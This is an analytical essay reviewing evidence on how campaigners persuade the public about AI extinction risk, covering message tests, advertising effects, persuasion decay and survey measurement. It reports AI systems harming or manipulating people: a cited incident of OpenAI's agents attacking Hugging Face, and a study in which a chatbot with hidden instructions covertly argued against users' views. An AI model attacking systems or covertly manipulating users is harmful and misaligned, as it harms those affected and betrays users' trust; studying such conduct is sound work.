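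The test also can't show whether any message changed what people believe, because Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not compare people's beliefs before and after. A message might score well because people already agree with it. In a survey that Seismic ran in five countries in June 2025, 57% of people were already concerned about what AI would do to jobs. People who choose a message as the one that would most make them act may also still not act. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

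### Evidence from other tests

In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner who broadly accepts Seismic's finding describes its paper as a single report arguing for one strategy. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, adds evidence from a randomised trial on the same question, which it reported in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 British adults in the trial read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post does not break this figure down by harm, so it does not show which harm persuaded people to sign.

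Extinction messages did badly in both countries, which makes it less likely that Seismic's wording was entirely to blame. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind environmental harm in the British one, though Seismic did not test environmental messages. Concern and willingness to act may also have different causes. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) report that the lab found AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. If both summaries are right, the harm that worried people most was not the one they were most willing to act on. The lab had warned in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise anyone outside it.

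The LessWrong post finds the same pattern in real protests, though the comparison is a poor one. About 300 people came to a London march by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while over 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes much less time than marching, and the people who signed also had a realistic chance of stopping the project, which they did.

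In at least one experiment, messages about a present harm changed people's views. Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, reports that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made little difference. Seismic wants changes in policy support like these, but they don't show what people think about catastrophe.

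### The Future of Life Institute's advertisements

The Future of Life Institute took much the same approach in Protect What's Human, the advertising campaign it launched in February 2026. The institute has worked on extreme, large-scale risks since 2014, but the script Hardin quotes does not mention extinction. It praises the hands that built America and includes the line "a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work". At the launch, the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI was erasing jobs, creeping into people's intimate lives and influencing young minds. His complaints are close to the two themes Seismic recommends. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, also spoke in support of the campaign.

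The advertisements started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars for each state, out of a possible total of $8 million. Hardin says that large majorities in all five states already strongly support regulating AI. If so, there is limited room to increase support, and the institute mainly needs politicians to notice it. The institute announced how much it might spend but not how it would tell whether the advertisements worked. It could have compared similar towns with and without the advertisements, to see whether people who lived where they ran were more likely to contact their representatives or consider AI when they voted. The advertisements probably wouldn't make viewers more worried about extinction, since the script gives them no reason to be.

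### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics think extinction messages do harm as well as failing to mobilise people. They argue that speculation about future systems distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a version of this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023.

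Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI catastrophe, one about immediate harms and one about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but as little as possible in wording.

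The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment (7% of the scale's range) and by 0.25 points in the third (6%). On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The effect is small, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people respond to a reminder of death by dismissing the message.

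If catastrophe headlines distract people from immediate harms, they should also lower ratings of those harms. The table shows the change in those ratings relative to people who saw no headlines.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
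| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven numbers is negative. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the only clear result in the table was the rise of 0.18 in February.

The strongest sign of distraction came in May, when people who read about catastrophe seemed to think immediate harms were more likely but would matter less. The second effect, a fall of 0.42, only just missed significance after the correction. It makes some sense, because a biased hiring program may look trivial next to the end of humanity. But the June experiment found no fall at all, and it had more participants, each of whom rated every statement, while those in May rated only one of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably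 conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction.

Their experiments cannot settle the whole dispute, because critics also worry about institutions. A newspaper's front page and a legislature's calendar have limited space, even if a person can worry about two things at once. The answers also raise doubts about how respondents understood the questions. In June they rated the impact of an AI catastrophe about the same as that of immediate harms. Anyone who had really pictured everyone dying would presumably have rated it much higher.

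### Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, dislikes this kind of message testing. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". When the extinction argument fails, these groups can move on to warfare, data centres, jobs or children. Ng therefore asks whether a group has a consistent position or just promotes whatever will sway people at the moment.

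Ng thinks this leads to bad laws. He believes the public already greatly overestimates the environmental harm from data centres, and that some companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. He compares the result to fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. Ng supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development, so he has a policy to promote, but that does not make his objection wrong.

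Campaigners can reply that choosing what to emphasise is not lying. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking might talk about his breathlessness and leave cancer for a later visit. She hasn't deceived him, as long as he is breathless and smoking is the cause. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* was not written as a reply to Ng, but it follows this principle fairly well. It says openly that catastrophic risk and present harms both matter, and that campaigners should lead with present harms because more people will act on them. Ng agrees that job losses and the welfare of children deserve serious attention.

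This defence only works if campaigners care whether people end up with an accurate picture, and Trippenbach and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. They point out that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may make such deaths seem more common than they are, because the example comes to mind so easily. They still recommend stories of this kind for raising the salience of AI, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that took this advice might win a good law and still leave parents more mistaken about the danger to their children than before. Campaigners may also be tempted to go further and provoke anger, since it was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial, according to the LessWrong post.

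### Does worry about jobs carry over?

If a campaign convinces people that AI threatens jobs and children, Trippenbach and colleagues expect the benefit to come through the law, whether or not those people become more worried about extinction. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and the same rules would help with more dangerous systems. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one agenda. They admit that legislators might stop at parental controls and content warnings.

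The LessWrong post offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The Act followed the death of a girl, Molly Russell, whose father campaigned about harmful content on Instagram, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The post acknowledges that the overlap between such laws and rules for the most advanced AI is the least proven part of its argument.

Leading with present harms could succeed without changing anybody's estimate of the chance of extinction. That would satisfy a campaigner who mainly wants testing and audits. But MIRI wants to halt the development of the most advanced systems, and a voter who is angry about chatbots has no obvious reason to support a halt. Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that people who support AI regulation mostly do so for reasons other than the ones AI safety groups care about.

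Beliefs might still carry over, and some present harms seem better suited to this than others. Someone who fears for her job is usually picturing AI that works well and does what her employer wants. The extinction argument is about AI that does not do what anyone wants, so her fear gives her little reason to accept it. A parent whose child has had a disturbing conversation with a chatbot has a concern closer to that argument, because the company presumably did not intend the chatbot to behave that way. The LessWrong post's author bets that such a parent will start to see why companies can't reliably make these systems safe, and then wonder what that means for more powerful ones.

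There is little evidence on whether this happens. Hoes and Gilardi found that people's ratings of catastrophe and of immediate harms clustered separately, which suggests that the two do not simply measure a general unease about AI. Their June experiment could test the question directly, since one group read only about immediate harms and then rated the risk of catastrophe as well. The published article does not report that comparison, but anyone could run it using the public data.

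*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) comes closest to testing the full sequence. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with groups of liberal and conservative men and women. The script opened with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe and finished with regulation. Engagious expected the opening to build enough trust for listeners to find the catastrophe believable.

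In the first round, the script supported the claim about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and they stopped treating the future risks as implausible fearmongering.

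So hearing about present harms was not enough to make people take the catastrophic risk seriously, at least among conservatives, and a real incident seems to have helped a great deal. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the new script admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction, which may have made people more receptive. Since every group heard about jobs and children first, nobody can tell whether that opening helped. A campaigner could find out by randomly assigning people to hear about jobs, about Hugging Face, about both or about neither, and asking them all how likely they think extinction is.

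## The case that campaigns change little

Many political scientists doubt that public campaigns change what people think, though campaigners who argue about what to tell the public about AI mostly assume that they change some minds. These political scientists suspect that a typical campaign mainly reaches people who already agree, moves the others slightly, and has almost no effect a few weeks later. Most of their evidence comes from election advertising, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly than warnings about AI.

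### Campaigns that missed their audience

Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, two American survey researchers, made the classic sceptical argument in a 1947 article, *Some Reasons Why Information Campaigns Fail*. They thought campaigns usually failed because of the audience, although campaigners often respond to a poor result by deciding to put out more material. Some people know little about any public issue and are hard to reach on all of them. People who are already interested pick up most of the information, and they prefer material that suits what they think. Two people can read the same leaflet and draw opposite conclusions, and someone who learns the facts may still not change her mind about what to do.

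A campaign that began in Cincinnati the same year to inform the city about the new United Nations ran into the first of these problems. *Report on an Educational Campaign* (Star and Hughes, 1950) describes surveys from before and after the campaign. In the first survey, people interested in the United Nations also tended to favour it, while well-informed people who weren't interested paid little attention to new information. The researchers therefore advised the organisers to aim at the groups that most needed informing. The second survey, after six months of intensive campaigning, found that the "voluminous and ingenious" materials had reached few people in those groups and that the audience for information about the United Nations had hardly grown.

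The Cincinnati campaign had no comparison city, so nobody can say what residents would have thought without it. The surveys are better evidence of the campaign's reach than of its persuasiveness, because people who never saw the materials can't tell us whether they were persuasive. Star and Hughes concluded that ordinary people take in information only when they can see that it affects their own lives, and the Seismic researchers now give similar advice about AI. Campaigners today have one advantage over Cincinnati's, which is that they can reach viewers who came for something else, as ControlAI does when it sponsors an episode of a popular science series.

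### How far an advertisement moves people

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) measured how advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign affected people who were sure to have seen them. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed a sample of Americans either some of that week's campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance advertisement. They tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people. On average, one advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in twenty moving by one point. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance.

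An average effect can be small because large effects in different groups cancel out. The three researchers looked for this and found little sign of it. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

Their results also show that a single experiment can mislead. The weekly estimates varied, mostly by chance, and the largest positive one was 0.43 points, according to the paper's *Errata*. Anyone who had run only that week's experiment would have reported an effect almost nine times the average. A striking result from one test of one AI video could be misleading for the same reason.

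Political campaigns also run their own tests but usually keep them private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses every test that one company, Swayable, ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, so nobody could have left out disappointing results. The tests covered 617 advertisements in 146 experiments, with over 500,000 respondents.

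| Election | Average change in vote choice | Spread between advertisements (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

If voters split evenly between two candidates, the standard deviation of vote choice is 50 percentage points, so even the 2.3-point effect is less than 0.05 standard deviations. Respondents also answered immediately after watching, and Hewitt and colleagues expect the effects in ordinary life to be much smaller. A field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) fits that expectation. They measured how online advertisements with over 1.1 million impressions affected the Democratic vote share in each precinct. The estimated effect was small, and precise enough to make a large one unlikely.

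The right-hand column of the table matters to anyone choosing between advertisements. An advertisement is often 50% more or 50% less persuasive than the average, but it is hard to predict which. Hewitt and colleagues coded each advertisement for the features that academics and consultants think important, such as a negative tone, new facts, testimonials, and attempts to arouse anger or enthusiasm. They found limited evidence at best that any of these features affected persuasiveness, and features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020. Their simulations suggest that a campaign should spend over 10% of its media budget on testing.

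O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reached a similar conclusion about persuasion in general. They drew on 1,149 studies of 30 choices that message writers face, such as whether to tell a story, whether to mention the other side's case, and how frightening to make a threat. The typical difference between the better and worse option was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the better version would be more persuaded than one who saw the worse version about 56% of the time.

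A writer also can't rely on the better option being better next time. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the next study's result will probably fall, whereas the more familiar confidence interval estimates only where the average lies. An option can be better on average, with a confidence interval well above zero, and still have a prediction interval that runs from harmful to helpful. They usually found this, even when they accounted for the conditions that are supposed to make an option work.

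These findings should make everyone in the LessWrong argument over MIRI's film less confident, because neither general theories nor professional judgement has predicted very well what persuades people.

O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that they measured the difference in persuasiveness between two messages, which can be small even when both are very persuasive. Their review is evidence that the choice between a story and a list of facts matters less than campaigners think. Sceptics who take it as evidence that campaigns fail are reading too much into it.

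### How quickly the effects fade

The best-known experiment on how persuasion fades took place in Texas in January 2006, during Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. The campaign let Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomly choose when its advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how many would run on television (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters every day. The main television advertisement showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said how proud he was of Texas.

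*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher on average in weeks when the advertisements ran. A week later the effect was practically zero, at −0.17 points. J-PAL estimates that the heaviest level of advertising cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter persuaded. That is a low price, but the voters did not stay persuaded until the March primary.

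*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) explains the pattern by distinguishing two ways of forming an opinion. Some people update a running tally whenever they hear something relevant, and keep the tally after they have forgotten what went into it. Others answer from whatever comes to mind when asked. An advertisement can affect the second group only while they still remember it, and most people seem to be in that group most of the time. This account resembles Petty and Cacioppo's prediction that careful thought produces more lasting attitudes. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment on urban growth in which strong arguments changed opinions, but three weeks later most of the change had disappeared, except among the few people who most enjoyed thinking.

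Hill and colleagues estimated that advertising effects in the 2000 presidential election had a half-life of about four days, though a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House, the half-life was one or two days, and they detected no lasting effect.

A short half-life puts a limit on what repetition can do. Suppose one day of advertising moves opinion by $a$ and the effect has a half-life of $h$ days. After $t$ days, $a \times 2^{-t/h}$ remains. If the campaign advertises every day and each day's advertisements have the same immediate effect, the total rises towards a ceiling:

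$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{a}{1 - 2^{-1/h}}$$

With a half-life of four days, the ceiling is about 6.3 times the effect of a single day, and the campaign nearly reaches it in a month. Another year of daily advertising would add almost nothing. If the campaign then stopped, over 99% of the effect would disappear within a month. With a half-life of one day, the ceiling is only twice the effect of a single day.

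Hill and colleagues estimate that the last week of a steady six-week campaign accounts for about half of its effect on polling day, whereas this formula would put the share at about 70%. So some of the effect built up over the earlier weeks, presumably among people who keep a running tally.

The effects of news may last longer than those of advertisements. In one of the experiments by Baum and colleagues, people who watched an MSNBC clip in favour of breaking up big technology companies wanted to break up 0.49 more companies, on average, than people who watched a cooking clip. A week later, the difference was 0.23, nearly half the original effect. A Fox News clip against break-ups lowered the average by 0.31, but a week later the difference had shrunk to 0.11, which could have been due to chance.

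In the first experiment, on legalising marijuana, a Fox article seemed to have a larger effect two weeks later than on the day participants read it. Participants could choose another article in between, so the later effect may not come from the first article alone.

That experiment was also meant to test whether a second article adds to the effect of the first. In each of two weeks, participants got an article from Fox, one from MSNBC or one about grocery shopping, and none of the nine possible combinations had more than 148 people. The estimated effect of two Fox articles ranged from −4.6 to +5.9 times the effect of one, so the second article might have backfired badly, done nothing or multiplied the effect several times. A bigger sample would help, but Baum and colleagues thought the number of people needed was unrealistic, because the study would have to detect a difference between two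 small effects.

Other evidence they review suggests that a second exposure adds less than the first, and sometimes nothing. If so, the upper limit given above is too high, and campaigners have little experimental evidence that repetition helps.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers who pay people to watch a video avoid the problem that the organisers in Cincinnati could not solve, which was getting people's attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and had voters in three American states use it for a month for tasks such as planning trips. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to groups.

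For eight weeks, one group used a version of a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot tried to change their minds about basic income.

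The single open conversation moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert arguments did (0.034). On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while the covert arguments shifted it by 1 point, which could have been due to chance. The covert effect is about as large as the effect of one campaign advertisement on opinions of a candidate.

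The covert chatbot had less effect than the open conversation partly because it rarely brought up basic income. It mentioned the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations with the covert group, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Among people who received the arguments because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, twice the effect on the covert group as a whole, but the open conversation was still five times as effective.

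The covert arguments were brief. Covert conversations that mentioned basic income had a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Any effect also had time to fade before the final survey. Among people who had an opportunity to discuss basic income within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14 SD. This is only weak evidence that fading mattered, because people who talk about the economy the day before a survey may differ from other people.

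The results also suggest that repetition doesn't help. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opening to argue covertly. The third of users with the most predicted openings received 2.4 times as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Users in the covert group were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it.

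Velez and colleagues report an effect that lasted three weeks, but it comes from a separate experiment on attitudes to social media. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. Those who heard the praise were 0.168 SD more favourable afterwards and 0.101 SD more favourable three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained. They measured the effect of the open conversation about basic income (0.36) only immediately afterwards, so it is unknown how much of it would have remained after three weeks.

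Campaigners against superintelligence state their aims openly, so they are not limited by the chatbot's need for secrecy, but they do face the same competition for attention. Someone half-listening to a sponsor's message before a science video is more like a member of the covert group than a participant paid to discuss the subject. If an extinction message moves beliefs by a third of a standard deviation in a survey experiment, campaigners should expect a much smaller effect from the same message on YouTube.

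### Where persuasion has worked better

The sceptics' best evidence comes from presidential elections, where nearly everyone already has an opinion about the candidates. Campaigns about AI extinction might change more minds, because most people have heard little about it and until recently neither American party had a clear position. The table of campaign tests gives this argument some support, since effects were larger in less prominent races than in the presidential race. Druckman also reports that people are harder to persuade when they are certain of an attitude or think it important, though he notes that one set of experiments persuaded people on gun control and the death penalty however strongly they felt.

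Experiments on policy arguments have produced some of the larger and longer-lasting effects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, had people read one of five newspaper opinion pieces. Readers' views on the topic moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers could still detect the change a month later. According to Baum and colleagues, about half of the change faded in the first ten days and the rest then held steady.

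The effects of the opinion pieces may have outlasted those of Perry's advertisement because the opinion pieces gave reasons and the advertisement didn't. That would favour MIRI's approach over a bare warning. But the two studies also differ in almost every other way. The opinion pieces were about policies, while the advertisement was about a politician, and people read the opinion pieces as part of a survey.

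In an experiment Druckman describes, Stanley and colleagues gave people arguments about five little-discussed policies, including fracking and the gold standard, and most participants kept their original view whatever they read. But this is compatible with a large average effect. Even the open conversation about basic income, which produced a shift of 21 points, left most people on the same side as before.

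Another reply is that even small effects can matter when a campaign reaches many people. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that replacing a below-average advertisement with an above-average one could decide a close election, although in a survey the two usually differ by no more than about three points, and by less in a presidential race. Decay matters less in an election because the effect only has to last until people vote. Hill and colleagues found that short-lived changes in opinion carried over into votes. A campaign that advertises heavily in the final week can therefore win with the votes of people who would have changed their minds back a week later.

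The most encouraging field result for campaigners concerns climate change, on which the parties disagreed strongly. Earlier research cited in Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis* found that 22% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats called global warming a high priority. Matthew Goldberg and Abel Gustafson, who described the trade-off between reach and effect, and two colleagues advertised to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia.

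The team wrote its online messages to appeal to conservative values. An advertising firm used models to find conservatives with middling views on climate change and, Grist reported, showed them the ads as often as possible in selected postal areas. The campaign ran for a month, and the researchers surveyed 1,600 residents of the two districts before and after. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports that Republicans' understanding of the dangers rose by several percentage points, and that many came to accept that human activity causes climate change.

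A gain of several points in ordinary life is large for political advertising. But this one came from a month of concentrated advertising to people the researchers had chosen because they seemed persuadable, so a national campaign could not be expected to produce the same gain in everyone. The survey was taken at the end of the month, so it cannot show whether the gain lasted after the advertisements stopped. In Texas, a gain of similar size disappeared within a week. The researchers also wrote, as quoted by The Journalist's Resource, that changing basic beliefs "does not always lead to changes in behaviors or policy support".

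### How much of this applies to AI

National leaders have begun to take positions on AI, which weakens the first of these replies. People who know little about AI extinction may still be easier to persuade than voters in a presidential race, but they will increasingly hear what their own side thinks. Druckman describes experiments by Arceneaux and Vander Wielen in which people read arguments and party positions on environmental policy. People who thought harder followed the arguments, while the others followed the party. On health care, a more prominent issue, even people who put in little effort relied on the arguments. Campaigners with good arguments are therefore likely to struggle on an issue that is remote from most people's lives and tied to a party, and AI extinction could become one.

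The evidence on how persuasion fades does not favour hurrying to persuade people before the parties do. Hill and colleagues found larger immediate effects in less prominent races than in the presidential race, but those effects also disappeared faster and more completely. People with no settled view are easily persuaded, but they also change back easily. An early campaign would need to keep going, or give people reasons they remember, to have much influence on what they think once party leaders have spoken.

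The argument from large numbers does not depend on AI staying out of party politics, but something must happen before opinion drifts back. A vote in a legislature can provide a deadline. ControlAI's online tools let people write to a lawmaker straight after watching a video, so the message arrives even if the writer later loses interest. Neither approach helps a campaigner who wants to change the public's view of the danger for years.

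The climate experiment is more useful as parties take sides, because it changed views among members of the more sceptical party, using messages designed for them. A comparable AI campaign would need different advertisements for different audiences. In focus groups, conservatives dismissed warnings from AI executives but took a real incident seriously, which suggests that advertisements for conservatives might work better if they described real incidents. AI campaigners would also have less evidence to point to than the climate advertisers did.

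Even if AI became a partisan issue, warnings could still persuade people in both parties. Druckman cites work by Coppock showing that people of different parties, ages and levels of education usually move in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when given the same information. If that holds for AI, a campaign could make Democrats and Republicans each slightly more worried while their leaders pulled them much further apart.

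## How attention, belief and understanding are measured

Campaigners and sceptics often disagree because they measure different things. ControlAI counts views and messages to lawmakers, the Seismic researchers asked people which message would be most likely to make them act, and political scientists mostly ask people how they will vote.

### Attention

Views and watch time are the easiest measures to collect, because platforms record them automatically, but they don't show whether people were watching closely. Lewis and Rao (2013) point out in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* that advertisers pay for each advertisement delivered, whether a person gives it full attention or ignores it completely. Clicks take some effort, and advertisers use them widely, but Lewis, Rao and Reiley, in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, distinguish them from advertising's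 effect on what people buy. A click doesn't show belief either, since someone might click on a video about AI extinction to laugh at it.

Researchers can ask people whether they remember a message, but they should also ask about an invented one, because some people will say they remember an advertisement that never ran. Search data doesn't depend on memory and covers whole populations, but it doesn't show why people searched. It may also understate the effect of a thorough video, since viewers who have heard the whole argument have less reason to look it up.

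A more demanding measure is whether people think of AI when nobody has mentioned it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes four surveys that asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who wrote "AI", "robots" or "computers" counted as aware, but "technology" was too vague to count. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in the latest survey. With a sample of about 300 people, the 24% has a margin of error of about five points.

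This method would count people as unaware if they know the argument well but think nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are all more likely, and it would count people as aware if they wrote "robots" because of a film. AI could also enter more people's top three because they had stopped worrying about pandemics. The post's author calls the method rough and says some answers were obviously inconsistent, but prefers it to asking for probabilities because many people will give a number even if they see no danger from AI.

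Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) used a similar open question with a larger sample, weighted to represent British adults. It notes that open questions are not always better, since a researcher may want to know what people think of a risk once they have heard of it.

The question is unprompted only the first time people answer it. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory asked it before and after people read or watched one of seven news items about AI. Of those who saw the most successful item, 52% showed more awareness of AI in their second answers. But someone who has just read an article about AI going rogue may list "AI" without believing the article. Asking again a month later would be a much better test.

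### Belief

The most direct way to measure belief is to ask for a probability, but the answer depends heavily on how the researcher asks. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, also surveyed 912 college graduates. They first asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey they asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. These were the median answers:

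| | As a percentage | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The two answers about extinction in general differ by a factor of 750,000. The examples may have drawn people towards tiny numbers, while a percentage question draws them towards whole numbers from 1 to 99. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%". If so, someone who wants to say "very unlikely" in the form "1 in X" will need a very large X.

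Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. A survey can therefore raise people's estimates just by asking for them. An experiment can still detect the effect of a message, because both groups answer the same question, but the measured size of that effect will depend on the answer format. For example, a rise from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 3 million is tenfold, but only 0.00003 percentage points.

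Answer options can also distort the result. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges and used the midpoint of each in their calculations. A move from 39% to 41% would count as a 20-point rise because it crosses from the 20–40% range into the 40–60% range, while a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes an earlier survey whose lowest option was 1%, labelled "no chance, almost no chance". For someone who put the risk at one in a million, the closest available answer was 10,000 times too high.

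Kestin and Soares also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A person who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think extinction unlikely.

Concern scales and statements of agreement are easier to answer, but harder to interpret. Nobody can say whether a concern of 7 out of 10 is too high. Initial agreement can also be so high that a message has little room to increase it. Before the Harvard event, 93% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%, an increase that a yes-or-no question would not have shown.

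Different measures of belief can rank the same messages differently. In the April 2023 study, an article in *The Economist* did best at getting people to name AI, and a Fox News video was among the worst. Yet both raised the average stated probability of extinction by about 8 points.

Feeling that a risk is close is also different from supporting a policy to address it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story with an AI system about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert-written story, this made cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites feel closer by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 SD). But it increased support for related policies by only 0.16 SD for science funding, against 0.54 SD for satellites, a difference that measuring closeness alone would not have revealed.

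### Understanding

Understanding involves several abilities, so no single question can measure it. Researchers can test each ability, but people can pass any of these tests without having the ability it is meant to measure.

| Test | Example | How someone might pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Can engineers reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend?" | She remembers a sentence from the video |
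| Explanation | "How could an AI system cause human extinction, step by step?" | She repeats the video's steps |
| Argument quality | "Which of these two arguments is stronger?" | She picks the longer one |
| Opposing case | "What is the best reason to think this won't happen?" | She repeats a well-known objection |
| Counterargument | Her estimate after she reads a rebuttal | She is stubborn |
| Stability | The same question six weeks later | She always gives her party's answer |

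Asking people for an explanation is probably the most useful of these measures. Graders who don't know which message a person saw can give a mark for each necessary step, such as why a system might have the wrong goals and why people might fail to switch it off. A researcher can identify people who are only repeating the video by adding a case it didn't cover, such as "A company promises that a member of staff can always turn the system off. When would that work, and when might it fail?" A person who understands the argument should have something to say about both.

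To test whether people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, researchers can ask them to rate arguments on both sides. Someone who rates every argument for extinction as strong and every argument against it as weak is probably reporting her conclusion rather than judging each argument. A person who changes her mind after a good rebuttal may understand the issue better than one who doesn't, so researchers should also give some people a good rebuttal and others a bad one, and see whether people respond more to the good one.

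An ideological Turing test is a demanding way to check whether people understand an opposing view. A person writes an argument for a view she rejects, and judges who hold that view try to tell it apart from arguments by people who believe it. Morris suggests using this test in debates about AI, so that each side has to show that it understands the other's arguments before answering them. In the 2022 tournament, 89 skilled forecasters and 80 experts disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the start.

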